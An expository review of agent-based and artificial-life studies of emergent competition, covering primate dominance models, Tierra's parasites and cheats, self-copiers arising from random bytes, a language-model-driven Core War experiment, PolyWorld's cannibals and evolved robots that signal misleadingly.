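Hemelrijk, Wantia and Isler (2008), in *Female Dominance over Males in Primates*, asked how female dominance depends on the make-up of the group. They measured it on a scale from 0, where every male outranks every female, to 1, where every female outranks every male. In their simulations, female dominance rose with the proportion of males. When there are more males, more of the fights are intense, and some males lose enough of them to fall in rank. Females also meet males more often, and an occasional unexpected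 win against a male raises a female's dominance value sharply.

This result depends heavily on the settings. Hemelrijk and colleagues tabulated the correlation between female dominance and the share of males for eight combinations of starting values and intensities (StepDom). The correlation was significant in one combination and not significant in six, and the table has no value for the other. In the significant case, males started at 32 with a StepDom of 1, and females started at 16 with a StepDom of 0.1. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings agree completely, was 0.94. It fell to 0.03 when they raised the females' StepDom to 0.8. Each correlation rests on only nine sex ratios, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected in some of the other combinations. Even so, the effect that the team compared with the primate data comes from agents that differed in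 both strength and aggression, so they were not identical.

The primate data are more solid. Across 22 species, females ranked higher relative to males in groups with a larger share of males. After a correction for shared ancestry, the share of males accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation, while the difference in body mass between the sexes accounted for almost none. Hemelrijk and colleagues had expected females to rank higher where males are not much bigger. Among macaques, the correlation was clear in 16 groups of despotic species but not significant in the six egalitarian groups. This fits the model, though with only six groups a real correlation could easily have been missed.

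A winner-loser effect can produce this correlation. Another possible explanation is that males let females win in exchange for mating, and that more males might do so where females are scarce. Hemelrijk and colleagues concede that they can't exclude this, because some of the females in the original studies may have been in heat.

### Crowding and forgetting

DomWorld's agents never forget a fight. In 1995 Eric Bonabeau, Guy Theraulaz and Jean-Louis Deneubourg proposed a simpler model in which they do. Lacasa and Luque, in *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, set out its rules. Agents with a status h of zero occupy a fraction ρ of the squares on a grid. An agent tries to move to a neighbouring square, and if another agent is already there, they fight. The chance that i beats j is:

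P = 1 / (1 + exp(η(hⱼ − hᵢ)))

The winner's status rises by 1 and the loser's falls by F, which is also 1 in the simplest case. The parameter η sets how strongly a lead in status affects the chance of winning. If η is 1, a single fight between equals gives the winner an 88 per cent chance of winning an immediate rematch, compared with less than 52 per cent in DomWorld. After each round, every status shrinks by a fraction μ, which represents the fading memory of past fights.

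Whether ranks form depends on which process is faster. Take two agents with a small gap in status, and let F be 1. A fight widens the gap by a factor of 1 + η on average, and if they fight in a share ρ of rounds, the gap changes each round by a factor of:

(1 − μ)(1 + ρη)

With η at 1 and μ at 0.1, this factor is 0.945 when they fight in 5 per cent of rounds, so a lead gained by luck fades. When they fight in 20 per cent of rounds, it is 1.08, and the lead grows. The factor reaches 1 at about 11 per cent. Lacasa and Luque's general formula for a large group, ρ = 4μ/(η(1 − μ)(1 + F)), gives a threshold of about 22 per cent with the same settings. Crowding alone could therefore turn a group of equal agents into a hierarchy.

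Physicists call such a sudden change a phase transition, and they have argued over whether the model has one. Stauffer's *Phase transition in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al* reports that he and a colleague had traced the original transition to results that had not settled. When they changed the rule so that the results did settle, inequality increased smoothly with density. Stauffer then replaced η with σ, a measure of the current inequality in agents' chances of winning. This made winning matter more in an unequal society, and his simulations showed a jump from equality to hierarchy at a density of about 0.32.

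Lacasa and Luque reached the opposite conclusion about both versions. They confirmed the transition in the original model with equations, but found that equality is stable at every density in Stauffer's version. If all agents are equal, σ is zero and each agent has an even chance of winning any fight, so a small lead gives no advantage and soon fades. Above a certain density a hierarchy is also stable, but a group reaches it only if it starts out unequal enough. Stauffer created that inequality in his simulations by leaving σ out of the formula for the first ten rounds. The review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) also describes both states as stable, with the starting conditions determining which one a group reaches.

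Lacasa and Luque's argument about Stauffer's version is convincing, since it also explains why the simulations showed a jump. Their defence of the original model is weaker because they replaced each random fight with its average result and ignored the grid, so their equations can't show how far chance and local crowding blur the threshold in an actual run.

### Did the fights make the ranks, or reveal them?

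All of these models assume a winner-loser effect, which experimenters have found in spiders, insects, crustaceans, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and sociospatial structure* (van Haeringen and Hemelrijk, 2022) acknowledges that most of this evidence comes from pairs of animals kept apart from any group, and cites a 2015 study of wild baboons as a recent exception.

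Bonabeau himself became cautious about such evidence. In *Dominance Orders in Animal Societies* (1999), Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg warned that apparent winner and loser effects could equally well arise because some animals were stronger all along. Suppose half the animals in a population are strong and win 80 per cent of their fights against average opponents, while the other half are weak and win 20 per cent. No animal changes with experience. An animal that has just won is probably strong, so its chance of winning the next fight is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. An animal that has just lost has a 32 per cent chance, so the results would look like winner and loser effects. To rule this out, an experimenter has to decide who wins the first fight, for instance by choosing a much weaker opponent, and then test whether the animal does better against an equal.

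In *Individual differences versus social dynamics in the formation of animal dominance hierarchies* (2002), the sociologist Ivan Chase, with Tovey and colleagues, let small groups of cichlid fish form hierarchies, separated the fish long enough for them to forget one another, and then put the same groups back together. The groups usually formed linear hierarchies again, but often with the fish in a different order, which should not have happened if size and strength fixed the ranks. Individual differences did matter, but they could not explain why the hierarchies were so regularly linear.

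Red cichlids tend to dominate blue ones in mixed pairs, but their advantage shrinks in a group. Hemelrijk and colleagues attribute this to red fish losing to other red fish, which cannot happen in a mixed pair. Large physical differences can still determine rank. In *Behavioural and neural correlates of social hierarchy formation in a sex-changing fish*, groups quickly formed hierarchies in order of body size. Strauss and colleagues note in their review that how individual differences and group dynamics combine is still an open question.

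Chase's results count against inborn rank, but he does not accept the winner-loser models either. He and Brent Lindquist recorded every attack in 14 groups of four hens and compared the results with simplified versions of three such models, including a version of DomWorld without the spatial component. None produced hierarchies as linear as the hens'. Lindquist and Chase concluded that hens know the pecking order and act to keep it linear, for example by transitive inference, in which a hen that loses to B and sees B lose to A gives way to A without a fight.

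Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk replied by restoring space to the model. They also raised StepDom to 9 to match the hens' linearity, although earlier work had kept it between 0 and 1. At that setting, after one fight between two agents with dominance values of 15, the winner has a 65 per cent chance of beating the same opponent again. Because they tuned the model to match linearity, that match is not evidence for the model, which has to be tested on the other measures. They also ran a version with random opponents instead of neighbours and a version with fixed dominance values.

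| Measure | Full model | Random opponents | Fixed values | Hens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully linear states | 98% | 99% | 96% | about 98% |
| Fights in which the last loser beat the same opponent | 3.9% | 7.8% | 8.5% | 2% |
| Share of those reversals in the first 60 fights | 9% | 12% | 14% | 51% |
| Fights in runs of repeated attacks on one victim | 52% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The full model comes closest to the hens on reversals. On repeated attacks, the version with fixed values is slightly closer than the full model, and only the version with random opponents is far off. None of the three versions matches the hens on timing, because the hens settled their disputes early while the agents had reversals throughout. The longest run of attacks on one victim was about 120 among the hens and 17 in the full model. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk suggest that the hens' runs were longer because a caged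 hen can't get away from her attacker, and because the observers counted single pecks, whereas each attack in the model is a whole fight.

They conclude that space is essential for a highly linear and stable hierarchy. Their results support this for stability, since reversals doubled without space, but linearity rose slightly. The version with fixed values is also a weaker test than it looks, because they copied those values from the end of full runs, so the winner-loser effect had already shaped them before it was switched off.

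### Replicating DomWorld

Bryson's group at the University of Bath wanted to test DomWorld because primatologists they worked with disagreed with it. No public copy of the program existed, so several students tried to rebuild it from Hemelrijk's papers, without quite reproducing the behaviour she had reported. Hagen Lehmann, a doctoral student, eventually found what was missing.

Having a working copy of DomWorld made its assumptions easier to examine, and Bryson objects to two of them: that any animal always has some chance of beating any other, and that upsets often change the ranking. In DomWorld, an agent with a dominance value of 5 beats one with a value of 25 one time in six. In most primate species, Bryson writes, a female's rank depends entirely on her mother's rank and her birth order, and whole family lines very rarely change places. Even male ranks seldom change in egalitarian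 macaques, and when they do, it is mostly because a male ages or moves to another group.

In *Agent-based modelling as scientific method*, Bryson, Ando and Lehmann (2007) nonetheless judged the model "not fragile". Its other results still held, including its explanation of why dominant animals end up at the centre, and modellers could extend it to correct the mismatches with macaques.

*Emergent Patterns of Social Affiliation in Primates, a Model* describes GrooFiWorld, a successor to DomWorld. GrooFiWorld's hierarchy was stable over time, and its social patterns stayed much the same even when the modellers left out the winner-loser effect and fixed every rank. These results answer Bryson's complaint about ranks in constant flux, but they also weaken the case for self-organised rank in monkeys. If the patterns appear when ranks are fixed in advance, they require only a steep hierarchy, and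 a hierarchy inherited from mothers would produce them just as well as one that grew out of fights.

Dominants can also end up at the centre of a group under rules other than DomWorld's for fighting and fleeing. *The EMO-Model* notes that real primates also avoid aggressors and monitor their location, and that different rules for movement and perception can produce a similar layout. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, individual differences in fleeing, avoidance of others or movement speed were each enough to put dominants in the middle. A biologist who finds the high-ranking baboons at the centre of a troop therefore can't infer from their position which of these rules the baboons follow.

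## Self-copying programs: parasites, cheats and cooperation without a goal

Unlike DomWorld's agents, the programs in Tierra, Thomas Ray's system of self-copying programs in computer memory, had no rule for dealing with one another. Yet the descendants of its one original program came to run each other's code and take over each other's processors, and some could copy themselves only with a neighbour's help.

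### How Tierra works

Tierra is a virtual computer, a program that behaves like a computer. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. Almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code, so Ray designed a language with only 32 different instructions. In Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other, the language has about 10¹¹ by Ray's count, which treats instructions containing different numbers as different instructions.

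Every program has its own virtual processor and its own block of memory. Other programs can't write to that block, but they can read it and run the code in it. The rest of the system works as follows:

- *Time slices.* The operating system gives each program a short turn on the real processor, one after another.
- *The reaper.* When the memory is about 80 per cent full, the system starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up when one of its instructions fails, so faulty programs tend to go early and old ones go eventually.
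- *Mutation.* The system flips one random bit for about every 10,000 instructions executed, and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also misfire now and then, for example by adding two instead of one.
- *Addressing by template.* In most machine code, a jump instruction contains the exact address of its destination. In Tierra it contains a pattern of zeros and ones, and the system looks for the nearest complementary pattern. A jump followed by 0001 leads to the nearest 1110, usually within a limit of 200 to 400 instructions. The search doesn't stop at the edge of the program's own block.

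Ray's first program, the "ancestor", has 80 instructions, 48 of which serve only as parts of templates. It finds the templates that mark its two ends, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a block of memory that size. A copying routine then fills the block one instruction at a time, and the finished copy receives its own processor. The first copy takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813. Ray wrote the ancestor to debug the simulator and gave it no other function.

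### From borrowed code to captured processors

Mutations in Tierra change instructions without adding or removing any, so they can't alter a program's length directly. New lengths appear when a program measures itself wrongly. In the most important case, a mutation flips one bit in the template at the start of the ancestor's copying routine, changing it from 1100 to 1110, which is also the template at the end of the program. The program's search for its own end then stops at the copying routine, so it calculates its length as 45 and produces a 45-instruction offspring without that routine.

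The offspring can't copy itself on its own. But when it calls the missing routine, the search continues into neighbouring memory. If the search reaches an ancestor, the offspring's processor runs the ancestor's routine and produces another 45-instruction program. These programs were Ray's parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million steps of a run.

The host keeps its code and its processor time, so it loses only through competition for space. The parasite has an advantage in that competition because its program is shorter, but only while hosts are common. When hosts become rare, many parasites fail to find a copying routine within range, their errors move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. When Ray switched mutation off, the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

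Some 79-instruction programs resisted parasites. When Ray placed one parasite between two of them, its descendants multiplied briefly and then died out, whereas parasites and ancestors could coexist indefinitely. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame the resistance. It differed from the original parasite by a single insertion, and 14 other types of the same length failed to invade. Ray (1994) writes in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* that parasites can escape this kind of immunity by measuring themselves again before each copy.

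Other hosts, called "hyper-parasites", captured the parasites' processors, and the parasites went extinct. One hyper-parasite had 80 instructions, like the ancestor, but differed from it in 19 of them. An ordinary copying routine returns control to the program that called it. The hyper-parasite's routine instead jumps to the hyper-parasite's main loop, which measures the hyper-parasite and stores its address and length in whichever processor is running the code. A parasite that uses the routine therefore makes one copy of itself, and after that its processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

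The memory was now full of close relatives, and 61-instruction programs arose that could copy themselves only in groups. To measure itself, one of these "social" programs jumps to a template at the end of its code rather than the beginning. If a similar program sits just before it in memory, the jump lands at the end of that neighbour, and the processor continues into the beginning of the original program. Without such a neighbour, the jump fails. Ray thinks the arrangement spread because it allowed shorter programs. The social programs are 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their templates have three digits instead of four. Three digits give only eight patterns, but programs that receive each other's jumps can use some patterns twice.

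The last step was a cheat of 27 instructions. When it lies between two social programs, it intercepts the jump from one to the other, loads its own address and length into the visiting processor, and passes control on. The social program's processor then copies the cheat. Ray says in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that the whole arms race took about a billion executed instructions.

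### No score, but a preference for short programs

Ray didn't write a fitness function, but one of his settings could act like one for program length. He could give every program an equal time slice or make the slice depend on the program's length. The ancestor needs 839 steps to copy itself, and about 800 of them are spent in a copying loop that takes ten steps per instruction. At the same rate, a 45-instruction parasite would need roughly 490 steps. With equal slices, a parasite that always found a host would copy itself about 1.7 times as fast as the ancestor. If slices were proportional to length, the ancestor's would be nearly 1.8 times as long as the parasite's, and the parasite's advantage would disappear.

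When Ray favoured short programs, small parasites multiplied, and these were the only communities whose ecology he explored in detail. When he made each program's slice of processor time proportional to its length, programs of 80-odd instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, and then programs of about 400 to 800 instructions abruptly replaced them. The parasites thus owed much of their success to how Ray allocated processor time. But unlike a fitness function for fighting, his allocation rule did not specify what a program does to its neighbours.

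The outcome of competition also depended on which programs were present. Ray started one run with self-copying programs of 20 different lengths and no mutation. After 30 million steps, only the eight shortest lengths were left. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths were present after the same number of steps, including the parasite's. He compared the parasite to a keystone species, one whose presence keeps many others from disappearing.

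### Coreworld and Avida

Tierra's forerunner, Coreworld, shows how much Tierra depended on protected memory and a forgiving language. Steen Rasmussen and colleagues built Coreworld by adding mutation to Core War. Its programs shared one memory and used up a local supply of energy as they ran. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) report in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* that mutation produced too many unstable programs for scientific experiments to be possible. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) write in *Computational Life* that simple two-instruction self-copiers often took over. When Rasmussen's team introduced a more complex self-copier by hand, it died out because its copying mechanism caused too many errors. Coreworld's programs competed for memory and energy, as Tierra's did, but complex self-copiers didn't last long enough to produce a sequence like the one Ray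 saw in Tierra.

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, gives experimenters more control. A program still has to copy itself, but it gets extra processor time if it performs logical tasks on numbers from its environment. The experimenter chooses the tasks and the rewards.

In Avida's host-parasite experiments, a parasite lives inside a host and runs on processor time it takes from the host. Fortuna and colleagues explain that a parasite can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same tasks. Suppose a host performs the tasks AND and OR, and a parasite performs only AND. A mutant host that performs only OR is immune until some parasite acquires OR as well. The mutant also loses any processor time it received for AND, so the experimenter can control how much a host loses by becoming resistant. Avida records every program and infection,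 and a researcher can restart the same community many times to see which results depend on chance.

Ray's parasites arose from a copying error, whereas Avida's experimenters program in the theft of processor time and the conditions for infection. Avida is therefore poor evidence that parasitism arises unprompted. It is better suited to studying what happens once parasitism exists, such as whether each parasite specialises in a few hosts or some parasites infect nearly all of them. Predation in Avida is partly built in, since the experimenters supply an attack instruction that kills a neighbour and yields part of its resources, but a program has to acquire that instruction by mutation.

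### Self-copiers from random bytes

Ray's simulation and Avida both started with a handwritten self-copying program, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started without one. They filled a soup with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes, in a language called BFF, where only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program for a limited number of steps, and then separated the halves. The computer did not score the programs, and their number stayed constant. They changed only when code overwrote itself or its partner, or through a little background mutation.

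In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copiers took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected takeovers by measuring how well the soup's contents compressed, since many copies of one string compress well. Random starting programs could not account for the takeovers, because only three of 1,000 runs lasting 128 rounds had one. When the researchers planted a hand-written self-copier, it took over within 128 rounds in 22 per cent of runs.

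Competition in this soup is harsher than in Tierra, where a program can't write over a living neighbour. A BFF program copies itself by overwriting its partner, so every new copy destroys another program. The team also ran 16-byte programs on a grid, using the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor. One kind of self-copier usually spread first and developed into several coexisting variants. Programs with a more efficient copying instruction later replaced these variants. The team describes its evidence for these later dynamics as anecdotal.

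Self-copiers didn't arise in every language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest self-copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. In a modified version, it was 25 bytes. Both spread when planted, but none arose from random bytes in either language, even after billions of executions. The researchers suspect that self-copiers rarely arise in languages where the shortest possible one is long.

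They also concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another, and that random mutation was not the main cause. Two members of the team have since revised this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises individual self-copiers before they spread, and counted how many programs each method had to test, on average, to find one:

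| How new programs arise | Programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, at the frequencies that interacting programs write | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 counted as an instruction | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program length apart. When the researchers mutated each byte with a probability of only 1 in 200, the low end of the rates they saw in interacting soups, the tuned search still did better and needed 1.9 million programs. Interaction works better than untuned random search, but choosing between instructions and other bytes with equal probability is enough to reverse the result.

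Interaction remains necessary for the takeover, because a program that never meets another has nothing to overwrite. When Knierim and colleagues also blocked some of the copying that joins pieces of code into longer strings, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over. The first self-copier can arise by chance, and the competition that the replicator equation describes begins when it meets other programs.

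### Language models as a source of mutations

*Digital Red Queen*, published in January 2026, returned to Core War with a language model in place of random mutation. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini a short manual for the game's language and asked it to write programs, called warriors, and to improve existing ones. In each round, an evolutionary search looked for a warrior that could beat the winners of earlier rounds. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place.

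The score is a designed objective that rewards killing. At every moment of a battle, the surviving warriors share a fixed number of points. In a battle between two, each gets 1 point if both survive to the end. If one makes the other crash halfway through, it gets 1.5 points and the other gets 0.5. The warriors' attacks are therefore expected, and they provide little evidence about whether aggression arises unprompted.

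Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors separately against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of these opponents, but on average a single one managed only 27.9 per cent. When the team instead ran many rounds, with earlier winners as opponents, the warriors became more robust against human-written warriors they had never met. Across 96 independent runs, they also became more alike in how well they did against each opponent, while their code stayed as varied as before. The team had not set this convergence as a goal, and they call it weak because it shows up only in statistics over many runs.

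Some groups of three warriors had no clear ranking because they formed a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Such cycles were common when each new warrior faced only the previous winner, and fell by 77 per cent when it faced up to ten earlier winners. A new warrior that only has to beat the last winner may well lose to an older one. The experimenter's choice of which opponents to keep can therefore affect how closely a set of competitors resembles a linear hierarchy.

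### "Parasite", "social" and "cheat" are the observer's words

Ray was an ecologist, and he described Tierra in ecological terms. He acknowledged in his longer paper that "what we see is what we know" and that biologists with other training would probably notice other familiar properties.

These labels are used loosely. Biologists usually call an organism a parasite if it harms its host, but Ray's parasites did no direct harm. He told the Messenger that a parasite was like someone reading your newspaper over your shoulder, and that a hyper-parasite was like a neighbour who rewires your electricity supply to the house next door. By that description, only the hyper-parasite behaves like a biological parasite. Fortuna and colleagues call Ray's parasites "cheaters", a word Ray reserved for the 27-instruction programs. Avida's parasites do take processor time from their hosts, so "parasite" covers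 two different relationships.

Ray also used words that imply a mind, writing that the hyper-parasite "deceives" the parasite. The hyper-parasite's code overwrites two numbers in the parasite's processor, but neither program represents the other or has any beliefs. The observed objective, "to exploit the host", is shorthand for which programs left descendants. The same events could also be described as code sharing, and Ray suggested that programmers might regard them as ways of optimising parallel programs.

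Describing these mechanisms doesn't require deciding whether the programs are selfish or sociable. A 45-instruction program can't copy itself alone but can do so near a program that has the copying routine. The hyper-parasite's code changes what a parasite's processor copies. A 61-instruction program fails without a similar program in front of it. Anyone can check these claims by removing a neighbouring program or tracing a processor's steps. The claims are enough to establish competition in the sense used here, because one type does better when another is absent.

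These experiments don't show dominance or status-seeking. A Tierran program's template search finds the nearest matching pattern, whichever program contains it, so the program cannot treat one particular neighbour as its superior. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that some of their Z80 self-copiers "compete for domination", but they mean that one type fills the grid.

### Did the novelty run out?

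Ray hoped for open-ended evolution, in which new forms never stop appearing. He argued that programs make this possible by becoming part of each other's environment, since every new way to exploit a neighbour creates an opportunity for a defence. His own long runs only partly support this.

When he selected for short programs at a high mutation rate, lengths fell quickly at first. The best run got down to 22 instructions, while others stuck at 27 or 30 no matter how long they continued. The 22-instruction program copied itself in 146 steps, 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor. When length brought no advantage, the programs of 400 to 800 instructions went through calm and chaotic periods, but their range of sizes never changed substantially, and two communities died out. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Tierra's dynamics as "limited but interesting".

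These plateaus are in program length and speed, which are only rough signs of new behaviour. Ray found the richest mixture of coexisting types at mutation rates a half or a quarter as high as the rate that shortened programs fastest.

A program from the end of a run of 15 billion steps had acquired two further refinements. It copied three instructions on each pass through its loop, a technique programmers call loop unrolling, and it obtained twice its normal share of processor time. Ray hadn't examined the rest of that run in detail, so we can't tell from it how often such refinements appeared.

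By 1994 he was planning a much larger Tierra, spread over thousands of networked computers, and hoped that a more complex environment would lead to more complex programs. He probably thought this was needed because a program in a uniform memory can gain only by copying faster or by using its neighbours' code and processors, and programs had already evolved several ways to do each in the first billion steps.

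If Tierra stops producing anything new, that would count heavily against it as a model of open-ended evolution. It would count much less against the claim that exploitation can arise without a goal, because one well-traced sequence of events is enough to support that claim. But extrapolating from parasites and cheats to more elaborate social behaviour would be risky, since running the same soup for longer may only have produced better copiers.

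## Evolved creatures and robots: what happened under designed scores and energy rules

Ray had few intentions for his programs' behaviour, so they could hardly depart from them. Most people who evolve creatures or robots have a result in mind, and they write it down as a score or as a list of how much energy each action uses. We can then compare the result they intended with the behaviour that evolved.

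### The cannibals of PolyWorld

Larry Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994) describes a flat simulated world where food grows at random and up to a few hundred creatures look for it. Each creature sees a strip of coloured pixels, which its neural network uses to control seven actions: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, focusing its vision and lighting up its front. Every action uses energy. A creature whose health runs out dies, and its body turns into food.

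Yaeger built fighting into the simulation from the start and made it a possible way to get food. Each creature has two stores of energy, one for its health and one for its value as food. An attack drains only the first, so a creature that dies of its injuries can still provide plenty of food.

He did not reward fighting, however. If too many creatures died early in a run, the program bred replacements using a score that rewarded eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy left. Once the population could sustain itself through its own births, the score no longer applied, and selection depended only on survival and reproduction.

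Several runs produced a kind of creature that hardly went anywhere. Yaeger called these creatures "indolent cannibals". They stayed close to their parents and offspring, and they mated with, fought, killed and ate one another. Yaeger's paper says only that they ate each other, although people sometimes claim that parents bred young in order to eat them.

The cannibals were most common in early versions, where parents did not have to give their offspring any of their own energy. Suppose a newborn starts with 40 units and mating uses 1 unit from each parent. If the parents then kill and eat the newborn, they gain up to 38 units between them, minus the energy spent on the fight. Yaeger fixed this by making each parent give the newborn a share of its own energy, with a gene that sets the size of the share. If the parents supply the 40 units themselves, mating and then eating the newborn leaves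 them at least 2 units worse off. After the change, cannibals appeared only in occasional outbreaks near the corners of the world, where creatures that moved badly tended to get stuck.

The same kind of colony still emerged when Yaeger stopped dead creatures from leaving any food. He concluded that its main advantage was a constant supply of mates rather than free food. An observer would probably have said, largely wrongly, that the colony's members lived by eating one another. The supply of mates may also explain why the new birth rule worked. When newborns arrive with energy that no other creature gave up, a colony can last without eating much if births keep up with deaths. Yaeger doesn't spell this out, but it would fit both results.

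In another population, whose world had deadly edges, creatures called "dervishes" spun rapidly, which kept them away from the edges. Their level of aggression rose and fell in waves across whole groups, and neighbours tended to settle on the same level. Yaeger thought this looked like tit-for-tat, the strategy of treating others as they have just treated you. In other populations, some creatures sped away when attacked and others fought back.

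Most of this evidence comes from watching the screen, where a creature turned redder as its urge to fight increased. Yaeger gives no counts of attacks, kept changing the program between runs, and describes only runs in which a population learned to sustain itself. The test with the food removed is stronger evidence because he changed one thing and looked for a difference. He did not record which creature gave way to which, so the fights establish competition but not dominance.

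### Robots that misled their rivals

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues ran repeated, controlled experiments in which they evolved robots in a detailed physical simulation. They then confirmed that the evolved controllers produced the same behaviour in real robots.

Ten robots at a time searched for food in a square arena, three metres on each side, that also contained poison. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range, by the colour of the paper underneath. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it detected food and lost one if it detected poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. The light used no energy and earned no points.

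Revealing the food could still reduce a robot's feeding time, because only eight robots fitted around it and they sometimes pushed one another away. If all ten crowded in, they could feed for at most 80 per cent of the time on average, whereas seven could all feed without interruption if the other three went elsewhere.

Floreano and colleagues evolved 100 colonies of ten robots for 500 generations. They varied whether the members of a colony were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether the program selected the best individual robots or every robot in the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times from new random starting points, and compared the results with those of colonies whose lights did not work.

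| Colony members | Selected to reproduce | Effect of working lights on score | How robots used the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best colonies | Higher | To mark food (12 runs) or poison (8 runs) |
| Identical | Best individuals | Higher | To mark food or poison |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Higher | To mark food or poison |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Lower | Away from food |

The points for food and poison were the same in all four cases, but the cases differed in whether a robot's genes could benefit when it helped the others. Among identical robots, any robot that gains from a signal shares the signaller's genes. When whole colonies reproduce, a signaller's genes can spread even if it loses some food itself. Neither condition held for unrelated robots selected one by one, and these were the ones that evolved to mislead one another.

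Those robots tended to shine their lights when they were far from the food. Yet in 17 of the 20 runs, they moved towards blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction evolved first. Early robots lit up at random, but they gathered at the food, so there was more blue light there and following it was useful. Once robots followed blue light, any robot that lit up elsewhere could draw rivals away from the food. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as expected if following the light had become less rewarding.

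Cooperation did not guarantee the best result either. Among identical robots selected by colony, those that marked the food scored about a third higher than those that marked the poison. But no colony switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. If signallers start marking food while the others still flee from blue light, the whole colony does worse, so selection removes the change before the others can adapt.

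*Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) puts these findings in more general terms. The more closely each robot's interest matches the group's welfare, the better the swarm performs on the user's objective. Shared information, as well as shared genes, can link robots' interests. In swarms where robots learn from one another, a robot may give up some of its own chance of survival to help those with which it shares information. So a designer who scores every robot correctly can still get misleading signals by choosing the wrong rule for which robots to copy.

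### Why the robots never went completely dark

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) looked more closely at the unrelated robots selected individually. It again used 100 groups of ten robots, 500 generations and 20 separate runs.

The researchers first made every robot emit blue light at random half the time. As the robots got better at finding food, the light concentrated around it, and within about ten generations the robots were moving towards the light. This confirmed the first half of the earlier explanation, because a robot could give away the food's location just by being there.

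The researchers then let the robots' use of the light evolve. They measured how well the direction of the blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect prediction). The value peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16, then fell steeply for 30 generations. From generation 52 onwards, robots were much less likely to light up near food than near poison.

Even so, some robots kept lighting up near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up there, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. About a third of the robots avoided blue light, while slightly more than a third were attracted to it at least twice as strongly as the average robot.

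Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a feedback that weakens selection. When rivals follow blue light closely, a robot that lights up beside the food soon attracts them and loses points. Selection therefore favours robots that stay dark, which makes the light less informative, and rivals stop following it so closely. A robot that lights up by the food then loses very little, so selection against lighting up becomes very weak, while mutation keeps producing robots that do it.

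The evidence for the feedback is suggestive but not very strong. Selection against lighting up near food was generally stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

They also tested the role of mutation by cutting its rate to a hundredth of its normal value halfway through. At the normal rate, about three of a new robot's 33 genes change. At the lower rate, robots emitted light near the food a third less often, which fits the explanation. But the light remained just as informative, because the robots were now better at finding food, and the larger number gathered there made up for the light that each robot had lost through selection against signalling.

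National Geographic covered the 2009 study under the headline *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, which better describes the 2007 result. In the later study, most robots withheld information, a minority revealed it, and blue light remained slightly useful for finding the food.

Neither result requires robots that understand what their rivals believe. In the 2007 version, ten inputs fed directly into three outputs, two for the tracks and one for the light. The light came on when a weighted sum of the inputs was above zero, so a strongly negative weight on the food sensor could keep the light off while the robot ate. *After 150 years of watching*, a 2022 paper on using artificial agents to study animal behaviour, calls such deception functional, meaning it has the effect of deceiving. Since functional deception can arise in very simple systems, the paper argues that comparisons between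 species should look at how complex and flexible a deception is, not just whether it occurs.

These robots couldn't have formed a pecking order in the sense used here. Their cameras gave them only the average amounts of red and blue light in four directions, so they couldn't recognise a particular rival.

### A contest for a cube

With some evolved creatures, the rivalry was the whole point. Karl Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows animated figures that he selected for swimming, walking, jumping, following or competing for a green cube. In the 1994 contest for the cube, two creatures made of jointed blocks started on opposite sides of it and had eight seconds to take control. If d₁ and d₂ are their final distances from the cube, the first creature's score is:

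f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

A creature that ends up 1 unit from the cube while its opponent is 3 units away scores 1.5, and the opponent scores 0.5. If it also pushes the opponent back to 7 units away, its score rises to 1.75. The two scores always add up to 2, so any gain for one creature is an equal loss for the other. The formula therefore rewards keeping an opponent away from the cube as well as reaching it, so it rewarded the creatures that pushed their opponents away.

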